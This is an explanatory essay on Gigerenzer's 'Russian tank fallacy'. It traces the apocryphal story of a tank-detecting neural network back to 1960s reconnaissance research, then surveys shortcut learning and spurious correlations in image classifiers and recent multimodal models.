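# Gigerenzer's "Russian tank fallacy": trusting a neural network because it appears to work

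## The story of the tank detector

In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used the term "Russian tank fallacy" for the assumption that a neural network which performs well does so for the reasons its makers intended. The name comes from an old story about a program that seemed to find tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Teachers and textbook writers have repeated the story for more than thirty years, though it probably never happened.

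A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To classify a photograph, a simple network multiplies the brightness of each point by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into an answer such as "tank" or "no tank". Larger networks repeat this operation through many layers. The makers collect photographs and label each with the right answer. A training procedure then changes the weights until the program's answers match the labels, without anyone specifying what a tank looks like.

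*Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a declassified American study of machines for sorting reconnaissance photographs, describes a system small enough to make the procedure easy to follow. The system reduced each picture to 400 measurements, each worth +1, 0 or −1. Its program held 400 weights, all zero at the start. It multiplied each measurement by its weight, added the products, and used the sign of the sum to assign the picture to one of two classes. Whenever the sum had the wrong sign or was too close to zero, the program moved each weight one step in the direction that would have improved the answer, except where the measurement was zero. It kept cycling through the pictures until a complete pass produced no errors.

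A perfect score on the training pictures proves little, because a program with enough weights can reach it by fitting the peculiarities of individual pictures. This is called overfitting, and it makes the network do worse on new pictures. To check for it, developers usually run a held-out test, in which they try the finished network on pictures they set aside before training. The 1966 engineers already distinguished between testing on the training pictures, which they called "memorization", and testing on different pictures of the same classes, which they called "generalization". They also suspected "over-training", because they had trained the program until no errors remained, which forced it to fit very poor examples as well as good ones.

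### The standard version

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the story this way in *Magical Categories* (2008). The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each group. The network then classified all 100 remaining photographs correctly. The researchers delivered it to the Pentagon, which soon sent it back, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. It turned out that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

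The network in the story had learned a general rule that held for every photograph the researchers owned, so its failure was not overfitting. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would have had to guess on the reserved ones, and guessing gets 100 such pictures right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The perfect score therefore ruled out both memorisation and luck. Dividing the collection could not expose the problem, because both halves showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones. A larger collection from the same days would not have helped either. Yudkowsky concludes that success on old cases guarantees success on new ones only if both come from the same process, and that even a slight difference in context cancels the guarantee.

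Many retellings leave out this point. Gwern Branwen, whose essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is the fullest inquiry into the story, notes that in some versions the network fails as soon as it is tested on pictures from outside the training set. Andrew Ilachinski tells it this way in his book *Cellular Automata* (2001). If those pictures came from the same collection, the network has a different fault, which a held-out test catches.

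### How the versions disagree

Branwen gathered more than twenty versions of the story, and they agree on very little. Some are set in the early days of neural networks, others in the 1980s, and one, from a 2002 lecture at Rice University, during the Gulf War. The customer is usually the US Army or the Pentagon, but some versions involve NATO researchers. The tanks may be in woods, in swamps or behind sand dunes. In N. Katherine Hayles's 2006 version, half of them are plywood, and the network has to tell real tanks from fakes.

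Even the weather differs between versions. Yudkowsky says the tanks were photographed on cloudy days, as does Neil Fraser (1998) in an early version on the web. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, three AI safety researchers who call the story apocryphal, say the days were sunny. In other versions the weather matters little. In Blay Whitby's (2012), the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and of the empty range after lunch, so the network distinguished them by the angle of the shadows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said in 2011 that a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently and one set of pictures had come out darker.

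Tellers of the story invent most freely when they describe how the fault was discovered. In Minsky's version, the researchers notice it within hours. In Fraser's, the Pentagon grows suspicious and commissions a new set of photographs. In Whitby's, the team shows the network a picture in which a dune completely hides the tank, and the program's output is still "tank". Students at Rice heard that robot tanks fired at everything or at nothing in a test with real vehicles.

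In most versions the network must tell tanks from scenery, and Russian tanks appear only in a smaller group where it must tell one side's tanks from the other's. Gordon Rugg's 2007 statistics textbook introduces "the story of the Russian tanks" as probably an urban legend. In his version, NATO researchers photograph their own tanks on sunny days in Arizona and use pictures of Warsaw Pact tanks on grey winter steppes. The network then answers almost at random in front of the military audience that was supposed to pay for the next stage. In 2017 Tomaso Poggio, who directed a research centre on brains and machines at MIT, gave the *New York Times* a shorter version, which the newspaper called a "classic parable". In it, the Army's program told American from Russian tanks with 100% accuracy, and analysts later realised that the American tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the Russian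 ones under cloud.

### What the record contains

No one has produced a report, a named researcher or a date for the failure, but the setting is real. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) records two briefings that March on trainable machines for reading reconnaissance photographs. The machines were the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and Conflex. The "tanks" in these papers are mostly storage tanks, but in the 1966 study engineers trained a simulation of Conflex to distinguish military tanks from terrain and other man-made objects. On new pictures it recognised 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, well below the perfect score in the story.

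The best candidate for the story's origin is a project that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described in a 1964 paper. They worked at Philco-Ford on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the Army, and Branwen finds that their image counts resemble those in the story. When Kanal looked back on the work in 1991, he mentioned no embarrassing failure. By his account, the method did well enough that the Army classified the final reports, which kept the team from publishing, and the promised money then went to a rival optical technique.

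There is also a technical reason to doubt that this system could have been detecting the weather instead of tanks. A 1962 report from the same project describes a preparatory step, the Laplacian, which its engineers valued because it "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest form, the operation takes four times the brightness of a point and subtracts the brightness of its four neighbours. If the whole photograph becomes lighter by *c*, the result changes by 4*c* − 4*c*, which is zero, so making a picture uniformly brighter or darker does not affect the later steps. Shadows do survive the operation because they have edges, and in some versions of the story the network learned to detect shadows. Here Branwen relies on the photographs themselves, which appear to have been taken from too low an altitude to show clouds and in similar lighting throughout.

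The other piece of evidence is the recollection of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who wrote to Yudkowsky in February 2013 that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, Fredkin had heard a speaker explain how a "random net" could learn to detect the tanks in a picture. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not write that anyone checked this. Branwen argues that Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would have heard if anyone had confirmed it, which is reasonable, but it is an argument from silence about an event fifty years old.

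Almost three decades then pass before the earliest version that Branwen can date firmly, in the BBC television series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast in November 1991. In 2017, Chris Brew recalled hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Branwen thinks the source for the BBC series was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, who published the story twice in 1992. Dreyfus used it to argue that a network will generalise as people do only if it shares their common-sense understanding of the world.

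Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) compares two texts in which Hubert Dreyfus tells the story. An article Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart calls it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural-network approach to AI). His own book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year as the article, repeats the passage nearly word for word but omits "the legend of", so the story reads as Army history. Neither text gives a source.

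In Branwen's reconstruction, which connects these points, Kanal or Randall gives the talk and Fredkin asks his question, which nobody there can answer. As people repeat the question, the possible flaw becomes an actual one. Secrecy and the loss of funding keep the team from publishing a rebuttal. The story doesn't explain how the flaw was discovered, so each teller invents an explanation, until one version reaches Dreyfus and stops changing once it is in print.

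This history is plausible, but most of its links are conjecture. The documents show that the Philco-Ford project existed, that Fredkin remembered asking such a question, and that the story was circulating by 1991. They do not show that Fredkin was listening to Kanal or Randall, and some details fit badly. Fredkin remembered a random net and, it seems, a single pair of pictures. Kanal's group used many pictures and set its weights by statistical estimation, explicitly instead of step-by-step training. The talk may have been about something else, since at least one other American team was training machines on tanks within a few years. The story remains unconfirmed on any of these readings, because there is no witness to the failure itself.

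### Whether to tell it anyway

The story still circulates despite doubts about its truth. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm done by AI systems, lists it as *Incident 29*, with the US government as both the alleged developer and the alleged victim. The entry describes the story as potentially apocryphal, and the reports filed under it include Branwen's essay, in which he argues that the incident did not take place.

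Fraser concedes that the story might be apocryphal but adds that "it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the main problem with neural networks so well. James Bridle takes much the same line in *New Dark Age* (2018), calling the story "probably apocryphal". This is partly right, since a thought experiment would make the logical point about held-out tests equally well. But Fraser also uses the story to illustrate that people can hardly analyse a trained network, and Bridle uses it to illustrate that artificial intelligence is ultimately inscrutable to us. The story is odd evidence for these claims, since in nearly every version somebody looks through the photographs and works out what went wrong.

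Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story. He argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI, and that people cannot learn from a myth how often networks pick up the wrong cue or how much damage this does. Researchers who build tools for finding such faults need actual faulty systems to test them on. He also fears that the story makes people complacent. It presents neural networks as toys that fail outside the laboratory in funny, obvious ways, but capable systems are already in use, and their failures can be much harder to see. Kaufman had noticed that the story also appeals to people because it lets them feel superior to the experts, and he counted this as a reason to distrust it.

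Branwen offers no evidence that audiences become complacent, and the fear may be exaggerated. Nor is there good evidence that the story protects anyone. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, knew the story well, yet he found that his own insect classifier had been relying on bubbles in the preserving alcohol. He admitted he had made "the oldest mistake in the book".

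## What Gigerenzer's fallacy says

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who studies how people make decisions when they are short of time or information. He was a director of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin for many years. He became known for defending heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information and, according to his research, often predict better than elaborate models.

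*How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* applies that argument to digital technology. In *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Gigerenzer (2025) rejects both technophobic panic and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to replace people with algorithms whenever possible. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book explains why self-driving cars "fall prey to the Russian Tank Fallacy". The German edition, *Klick*, has a chapter on these cars directly before one on common sense.

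The publisher's phrase "fall prey" is loose, because the fallacy is an assumption about why a network performs well, and people make that assumption, not cars. The most sensible reading is that self-driving cars are a case where people are prone to the error. The network's fault (it responds to clouds) is separate from the person's error (concluding from the score that it responds to tanks), and each can occur without the other. An engineer who suspects the clouds and keeps the network in the laboratory has a faulty network but has not committed the fallacy. A customer who trusts a sound tank detector purely because of its score has still reasoned badly, even though the detector does respond to tanks.

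### The inference, step by step

Call the feature that the makers want the network to use, such as the shape of a tank, the intended cue. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. The network scored well on its held-out test.
2. A network that scores well on such a test must be using the intended cue.
3. So this network is using the intended cue.
4. A network that uses the intended cue will also work elsewhere.
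5. So this network will work elsewhere.

Line 2 is the problem, because in the standard version of the story a rule that detects clouds gets the same perfect score as a rule that detects tanks. We therefore cannot tell from the score which rule the network learned.

A perfect test score is still evidence that the network has learned to recognise tanks. Suppose that before the test a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that it has learned to recognise tanks, a 10% chance that it has learned to recognise clouds and a 60% chance that it has learned nothing useful. A perfect score nearly rules out the last possibility. The score was equally likely under the other two, so their ratio stays at three to one, and the chances become about 75% for tanks and 25% for clouds. The researcher is right to be more confident in the network than before, but wrong to ignore the 25% chance that it has learned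 to recognise clouds.

This doesn't show that the network has learned to detect clouds. The conclusion may well be true, but the network's apparent success isn't enough to be sure of it. The network could even work elsewhere for the wrong reason, if armies happened to move their tanks only under cloud.

Line 4 can also fail when the network uses the right cues. The *Publishers Weekly* review highlights Gigerenzer's account of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on which IBM's program Watson beat two human champions. The contest excluded certain kinds of question because people expected Watson to get them wrong. Watson could have answered every remaining question for excellent reasons and still have been unreliable on the excluded ones.

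### Sharpshooters and turkeys

Gigerenzer also uses two other names for misplaced confidence, and both are easy to confuse with the tank fallacy.

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is named after a shooter who fires at a wall and then paints a target around the holes. William Forbes, who reviewed Gigerenzer's book for a finance journal in 2024, explains it as praising a model for how well it fits the data used to build it, while ignoring how badly it predicts anything else. A held-out test guards against this mistake by checking the model's predictions on data that weren't used to build it. But the tank network passed such a test, so a researcher can avoid the sharpshooter fallacy and still commit the tank fallacy.

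In *Psychological AI*, a set of slides from 2021, Gigerenzer tells forecasters to check their models "out of population" and not just "out of sample". An out-of-sample test is the ordinary held-out test. The stricter out-of-population test, which would have helped here, uses cases from a different source, such as another place or a later period.

His favourite illustration is Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated the spread of flu from Google searches. He told the interviewer in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation* that Google's engineers went through about 50 million search terms and 450 million candidate models before settling on 45 terms. They trained the program on data from 2003 to 2007, and it did well when tested on the following year. But it missed the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009 because it had learned from past data that flu comes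 in winter. It had relied on the season, much as the network in the tank story relied on the clouds. The engineers then raised the number of variables to 160, but this did not fix the problem.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared Google's program with a rule that uses a single number. It predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal last week's. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, against 0.38 for Google's program. This result favors simplicity, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks a predictor must work for the right reasons. The rule contains nothing about viruses or symptoms and relies only on a correlation that happens to hold when the season changes.

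The turkey illusion concerns predicting the future from the past. Gigerenzer traces it to Bertrand Russell, whose example was a chicken, and to a later article by Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth. A farmer feeds a turkey every morning, and each feeding makes the turkey more confident of the next. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of another feeding after *n* feedings as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 99% after a hundred days. If day 101 is the day before Thanksgiving, the turkey is most confident of being fed on the day it is killed.

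The turkey's error is partly similar, since the turkey also misreads why things have been going well. But the turkey relies on an unbroken run and is harmed when circumstances change. The network in the tank story was already faulty when the researchers finished it, and a single photograph of a tank in sunshine could have revealed the fault then.

### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer explains such failures more broadly with what he calls the stable-world principle. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview about the book, he says that algorithms will be much better than people at chess, Go and routine industrial work, where nothing changes unexpectedly. He says they do badly when human behaviour is involved or when somebody has to predict the future. The summary of his talk in UCTV's *Common Sense and AI with Gerd Gigerenzer* (2023) adds that complex algorithms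 need large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty whether data are plentiful or not.

The mathematical part of his case begins with a standard formula:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many possible training samples. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is whatever no model could predict. Complex models tend to have low bias and high variance because they estimate so much. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of dividing money among investments. For *N* investments, it requires *N* expected returns, *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1)/2 covariances, or 1,325 estimates for 50 investments. According to Gigerenzer, Markowitz split his own retirement savings equally. An equal split may be biased, but it has no variance because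 it requires no estimates.

This argument explains less about the tank network's failure than it might seem to. The formula usually assumes that training and test cases come from the same population, and variance shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the network's fault would not have. It is also hard to blame the failure on an unstable world, because a tank looks much the same from one week to the next. The researchers had collected a lopsided set of photographs. So the fallacy doesn't depend on the stable-world principle, and a reader can accept either one without the other. The principle does help in judging when the fallacy will cause harm, because nobody will notice the error as long as tanks and clouds keep appearing together.

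Gigerenzer also argues that networks make mistakes no person would make. He told Fractal that children recognise school buses after seeing one or a few, while a deep network (one with many layers) needs thousands of pictures and may still classify horizontal yellow stripes as a school bus. Forbes cites another example from the book, in which a program was shown a photograph of an aeroplane with its wing striking a highway and described it as a plane parked at an airport. Forbes concludes that such systems may make fewer errors than people but make some that look insane.

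The stripes are good evidence against line 2 of the inference. A network can label real buses correctly while using a rule that also accepts images that are clearly not buses, and a test on ordinary photographs will not reveal this. The stripes are weaker evidence about how often a network will fail in use, since such patterns are rare on roads.

### Self-driving cars

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale that ends at Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. A Level 4 car also drives itself, but only in certain areas or conditions. Gigerenzer predicted that Level 4 cars would come but Level 5 cars would not. The blogger Performative Bafflement, in *human relevances last gasp*, quotes the passage of the book in which Gigerenzer expects cities and roads to change to suit the algorithms, with "wired highways from which human drivers are banned". He still expected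 Level 4 cars with new infrastructure in a later interview, according to the notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*.

His reason is that ordinary traffic is not a stable world. McQueen, in *Book Review*, recounts his example of a small child at the edge of the road. A human driver who sees a parent beside the child knows that the child is less likely to run out. On Gigerenzer's account, the car cannot judge this because it has no concept of a pedestrian. The tank fallacy presumably applies to cars because one that has braked for every pedestrian in its tests may seem to understand pedestrians when it has only learned what usually appears with them.

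The blogger Performative Bafflement objects to the prediction, saying that passengers could already book fully autonomous cars while Gigerenzer was writing. Citing unnamed studies, the blogger reports that Waymo's robotaxis have 85% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than cars with human drivers, and 57% fewer police-reported crashes.

Gigerenzer's prediction is so far literally correct. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and they take passengers only within areas the company has chosen. Performative Bafflement's complaint that he said there would never be self-driving cars leaves out half of what he said. But his reasoning has held up much less well. He thought the algorithms would need a more predictable environment, yet Waymo built its record on public streets full of human drivers and pedestrians, whose unpredictability should have defeated it by his reasoning.

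A passenger can trust the cars without committing the tank fallacy. The crash figures come from driving on real roads, so a passenger who expects the next ride on those streets to be safer than one with a human driver needs to assume only that the streets will stay roughly as they were, not any theory about what the car has learned. Someone commits the fallacy by arguing from the same figures that the cars understand pedestrians and would therefore cope just as well in a city quite unlike those where they have driven.

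### Whether he underrates AI

Gerhard Vowe argues in his review, as summarised by the German research institute CAIS, that Gigerenzer underestimates how quickly AI learns, for instance in processing language. Of the criticisms of the book, this one has held up best. Performative Bafflement makes it more rudely, calling the book a series of cherry-picked failures and complaining that it ignores the GPT language models despite being published in 2022.

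The critics were right about this. Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist that a deep network is basically a sophisticated form of regression, the statistical technique of fitting a formula to data. He said more computing power won't turn it into a superintelligence, just as more horsepower won't turn a car into something else. His description fits the parts of a network fairly well, but it was a poor guide to what the whole network could do. Language models are built from the same kind of parts, and they now write working software and discuss almost any subject, tasks very different from playing chess.

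The stable-world principle could accommodate this if "stable" were defined broadly enough. The notes to the El Podcast interview list translation alongside chess as an area where AI works, although no rulebook settles what a good translation is. Waymo's streets might also count as stable once the company has mapped them. But if people identify stable situations by seeing where AI succeeds, the principle no longer predicts anything.

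Performative Bafflement also objects that Gigerenzer faults algorithms for being imperfect when unaided people would do much worse, and doubts that someone should read all ten thousand applications for a job. This objection partly fails, because the alternative Gigerenzer proposes is often just a simpler algorithm, like the one-number flu rule. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023), a paper with the same title as his slides, presents the flu result and a second case as an "existence proof" that psychology can help in designing algorithms. Two cases can support that modest claim, but not the much larger claim that complex models have no advantage wherever there is uncertainty.

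The best reply on Gigerenzer's behalf is that the tank fallacy does not depend on AI being weak. Even if Vowe is right about the learning curve, line 2 would still be false. A network that learns faster will pass its tests sooner, but if every tank in the collection stands under a cloud, those tests still won't show whether it has learned to recognize tanks or clouds.

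## How a network succeeds by the wrong cue

Researchers now call the fault in the tank story shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) list "the tank legend" among the older names for this fault. They sort the rules a network might learn by the tests each rule can pass. An overfitted rule fails the held-out test. A shortcut passes it but fails on cases that differ systematically from the training data (distribution shift), because it relies on something other than the intended cue. The intended rule passes both tests.

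A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the collected data but may not hold elsewhere. A network does not necessarily use a spurious correlation that its data contain. If it fails under changed conditions, that does not necessarily mean it relied on one, since a sound tank detector may also fail in fog.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the pictures marked shape as the right choice. A convolutional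 network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position, so a network's design also affects what it learns.

### Why training favours the weather

Training only reduces errors on the labelled pictures, so a network can use any feature that predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues say that the usual training method favours simple rules, and that the usual way of scoring errors tends to stop a network from learning more once it has found a simple predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that the intended feature may be noisier than the spurious one, which makes the shortcut more accurate on the data at hand.

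Suppose half the photographs in a collection contain a tank. Guessing "tank" whenever the sky is cloudy is right 95% of the time, while judging by shape is right only 90% of the time because camouflage blurs the outlines. Training therefore favours the weather rule, which also scores higher on held-out photographs from the same collection.

Using both cues wouldn't improve the network's answers if the two rules make their mistakes independently. Only the weather rule is right on 9.5% of the photographs, and only the shape rule is right on 4.5%, so they disagree on 14%. The best policy is to follow the weather whenever they disagree, which gives the same answers as ignoring shape. Even an ideal learner with no bias toward simple rules would therefore classify the photographs by the weather.

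Now take the network somewhere the weather has nothing to do with tanks. The weather rule falls to 50% and the shape rule stays at 90%. Testers could have found this out beforehand by photographing tanks and empty forest in both kinds of weather and scoring the four groups separately:

| Photographs | Share of the original collection | Weather rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
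| Tank, cloudy | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Tank, clear | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| No tank, cloudy | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| No tank, clear | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |

The weather rule averages 50% when each group has equal numbers. Its worst-group accuracy, or its score in the group where it does worst, is zero. It scored 95% on the original collection only because the two groups it gets wrong were so small, and in the standard tank story those groups are empty.

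If a network classifies 100 test photographs without a mistake, researchers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3%, because a network with a true error rate of 3% would get all 100 right only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this limit applies only to photographs collected in the same way, so the error rate for tanks in sunshine could still be any value.

### Bubbles, copyright marks and hospitals

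Dietterich's insect classifier, which relied on bubbles in the preserving alcohol, is the real case closest to the story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes his account. The project covered 54 classes of insect, with specimens kept in vials in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed one box at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days, so each class acquired its own bubbles. Dietterich advises randomising the order even if you don't know what you are guarding against. The bubbles would still have been there, but they would no longer have matched the insects. He gives no accuracy figures, so the case shows how a shortcut arises better than it shows how much the shortcut matters.

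*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the X-rays from these two systems by hospital alone gave 0.861.

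A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. This shows that the X-rays contained the cue, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Better evidence comes from their experiment with training sets that had the same overall rate of pneumonia, divided differently between the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the networks did better on the combined test than when the rates were equal, but they did no better on the Indiana X-rays.

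The network was still of some use in Indiana, and its 0.931 was the misleading score. When it was tested on each of its own hospitals separately, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help it predict the diagnosis, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did no worse in Indiana, although that score is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found that a classifier identified horses partly by a copyright mark. The mark appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. Cutting out the mark lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". The classifier also responded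 to riders and wooden hurdles.

The classifier was an older kind of program, based on statistics of small patches of the image, although people often cite this case as a failure of deep learning. A deep network trained on the same pictures responded to the horse and rider, and hardly changed its answer when the mark was removed. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding around many of them.

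### When a cue counts as wrong

The ruler in skin-cancer photographs is less clearly a wrong cue than the bubbles used to recognise an insect. According to press coverage that Branwen quotes, one classifier was more likely to call a growth malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure only the growths that worry them. Branwen asks whether relying on the ruler would make the program any worse in practice, since dermatologists will keep measuring.

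In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. By that standard the link between rulers and cancer is spurious, because rulers don't cause cancer. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) point out that such a link can still be stable and useful. The moon drives the tides and also lights the night, so bright nights help predict the tides without causing them. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers, and only 12 used the causal definition. The most common test, in 126 papers, was whether the link holds for new data. Other tests were whether the feature was relevant, whether a person would use it, and whether using it did harm.

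If the test of a cue is whether it stays reliable elsewhere, the ruler's value depends on where the program is used. In a clinic where doctors photograph growths and measure the suspicious ones, a ruler in the photo shows that the doctor found the growth suspicious. When a patient takes the picture at home, the ruler carries no information, and its absence could lead the program to classify a dangerous growth as safe. Even in a clinic, a dermatologist who wants a second opinion may get back only the suspicion that led her to measure the growth, so the program could be highly accurate without telling her anything new.

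The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates links that exist in the world from links that arise when people collect the data. Water birds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds is an accident of collection. The clouds in the tank story are also an accident of collection, while the ruler is more like the water. Links that exist in the world are more likely to last, but it is still sensible to try the program in various hospitals and follow up the patients, as Branwen proposes for a similar case, the purple ink that doctors use to mark suspicious skin.

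### Shortcuts in current models

The pneumonia and horse classifiers date from the 2010s. Today's language models, and the vision-language models that also accept images, learn from far more data and can do many more tasks, but they still sometimes give the right answer for an unsound reason.

In February 2026 a question spread across social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A model may choose "drive" because the car must come along, or because it favours the cautious option in such questions. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a tiny edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden obstacle and reverses the right answer. Photographing tanks in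 both kinds of weather applies the same idea.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in nearly every trial when the obstacle was present. When it was absent, the model acted as if it were there 18% of the time. Across the ten models, this rate ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with 10% for human raters, whose ratings had also helped to select the scenarios. A model that ignored the obstacle and always chose the cautious option would have made this error 100% of the time, so the models were mostly responding to the obstacle. But testing only with the obstacle present made all ten look better than they were.

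A model can often answer questions about a picture without the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that is luck, since guessing also earns marks on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, leaving out the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck cannot explain. Since the model only reads text, we can tell without looking inside it that it was using the wrong cue.

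A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text alone. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, where guessing would give 20%. They then took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a different answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues interpret this drop as reliance on brittle associations, though they concede that the new images may have been harder. The result is also evidence that GPT-5 did not simply ignore the images, because it would then have kept its old answers, nearly all of which would now have been wrong.

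The most recent of these studies, *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), examined 32,688 questions that come with several images and are supposed to require more than one. For 24.2% of them, a single image or the question alone was enough. Removing such questions improves the test but doesn't fix the models. On questions that did need several images, 75–85% of the wrong answers from three smaller open models repeated an answer the same model had given when shown only one image, compared with about half expected by chance.

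### Branwen's objections

Branwen accepts that faults like these occur but thinks the tank story exaggerates them. He argues that a modern network is very unlikely to become a pure brightness detector. Developers commonly even out the brightness of pictures and randomly crop, recolour or darken the training images. They also tend to start with a network already trained, or "pretrained", on a million or more varied photographs, and a trick that works for tanks is little use for recognising a thousand other things.

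He is probably right about brightness, but networks can still learn other shortcuts. The pneumonia network and the deep network that used blue padding had both been pretrained on ImageNet, the standard collection of this kind. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that pretraining can itself introduce shortcuts. People photograph different subjects with different settings (football with longer lenses than plots of land, for instance), and cameras and image compression leave traces too faint to see. The researchers recompressed the ImageNet pictures so that each category tended to have its own compression setting, and varied the strength of this link. Networks trained with a strong link did worse on the original test pictures and better on test pictures with the same link, as the weather rule would.

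The same study supports Branwen's point about altering training images. Adding random colour changes, blur and greyscale made a network much less sensitive to these traces, which makes sense because blurring destroys faint patterns. This method is less promising for a cue like the grass behind a cow, which remains visible in a blurred picture.

More and better training data help, as Branwen expected, but a bigger network does not replace them. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models, partly on pictures of city and country cars pasted into matching or mismatched scenes. When models differed only in size, the larger ones gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.2 points on average in their worst group of car pictures, though about as many improved in that group as got worse. Models trained on more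 data tended to do better in that group. Those trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that extra training against shortcuts, using artificial examples, made vision-language models better at resisting spurious correlations they had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance.

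Branwen also argues that accuracy usually drops on new collections instead of collapsing. He cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car detector fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on another collection. The pneumonia network fits this pattern. But an average can hide a collapse in one group. Sarridis and colleagues describe three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet. In their worst group of car pictures, the models scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%, the last of which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

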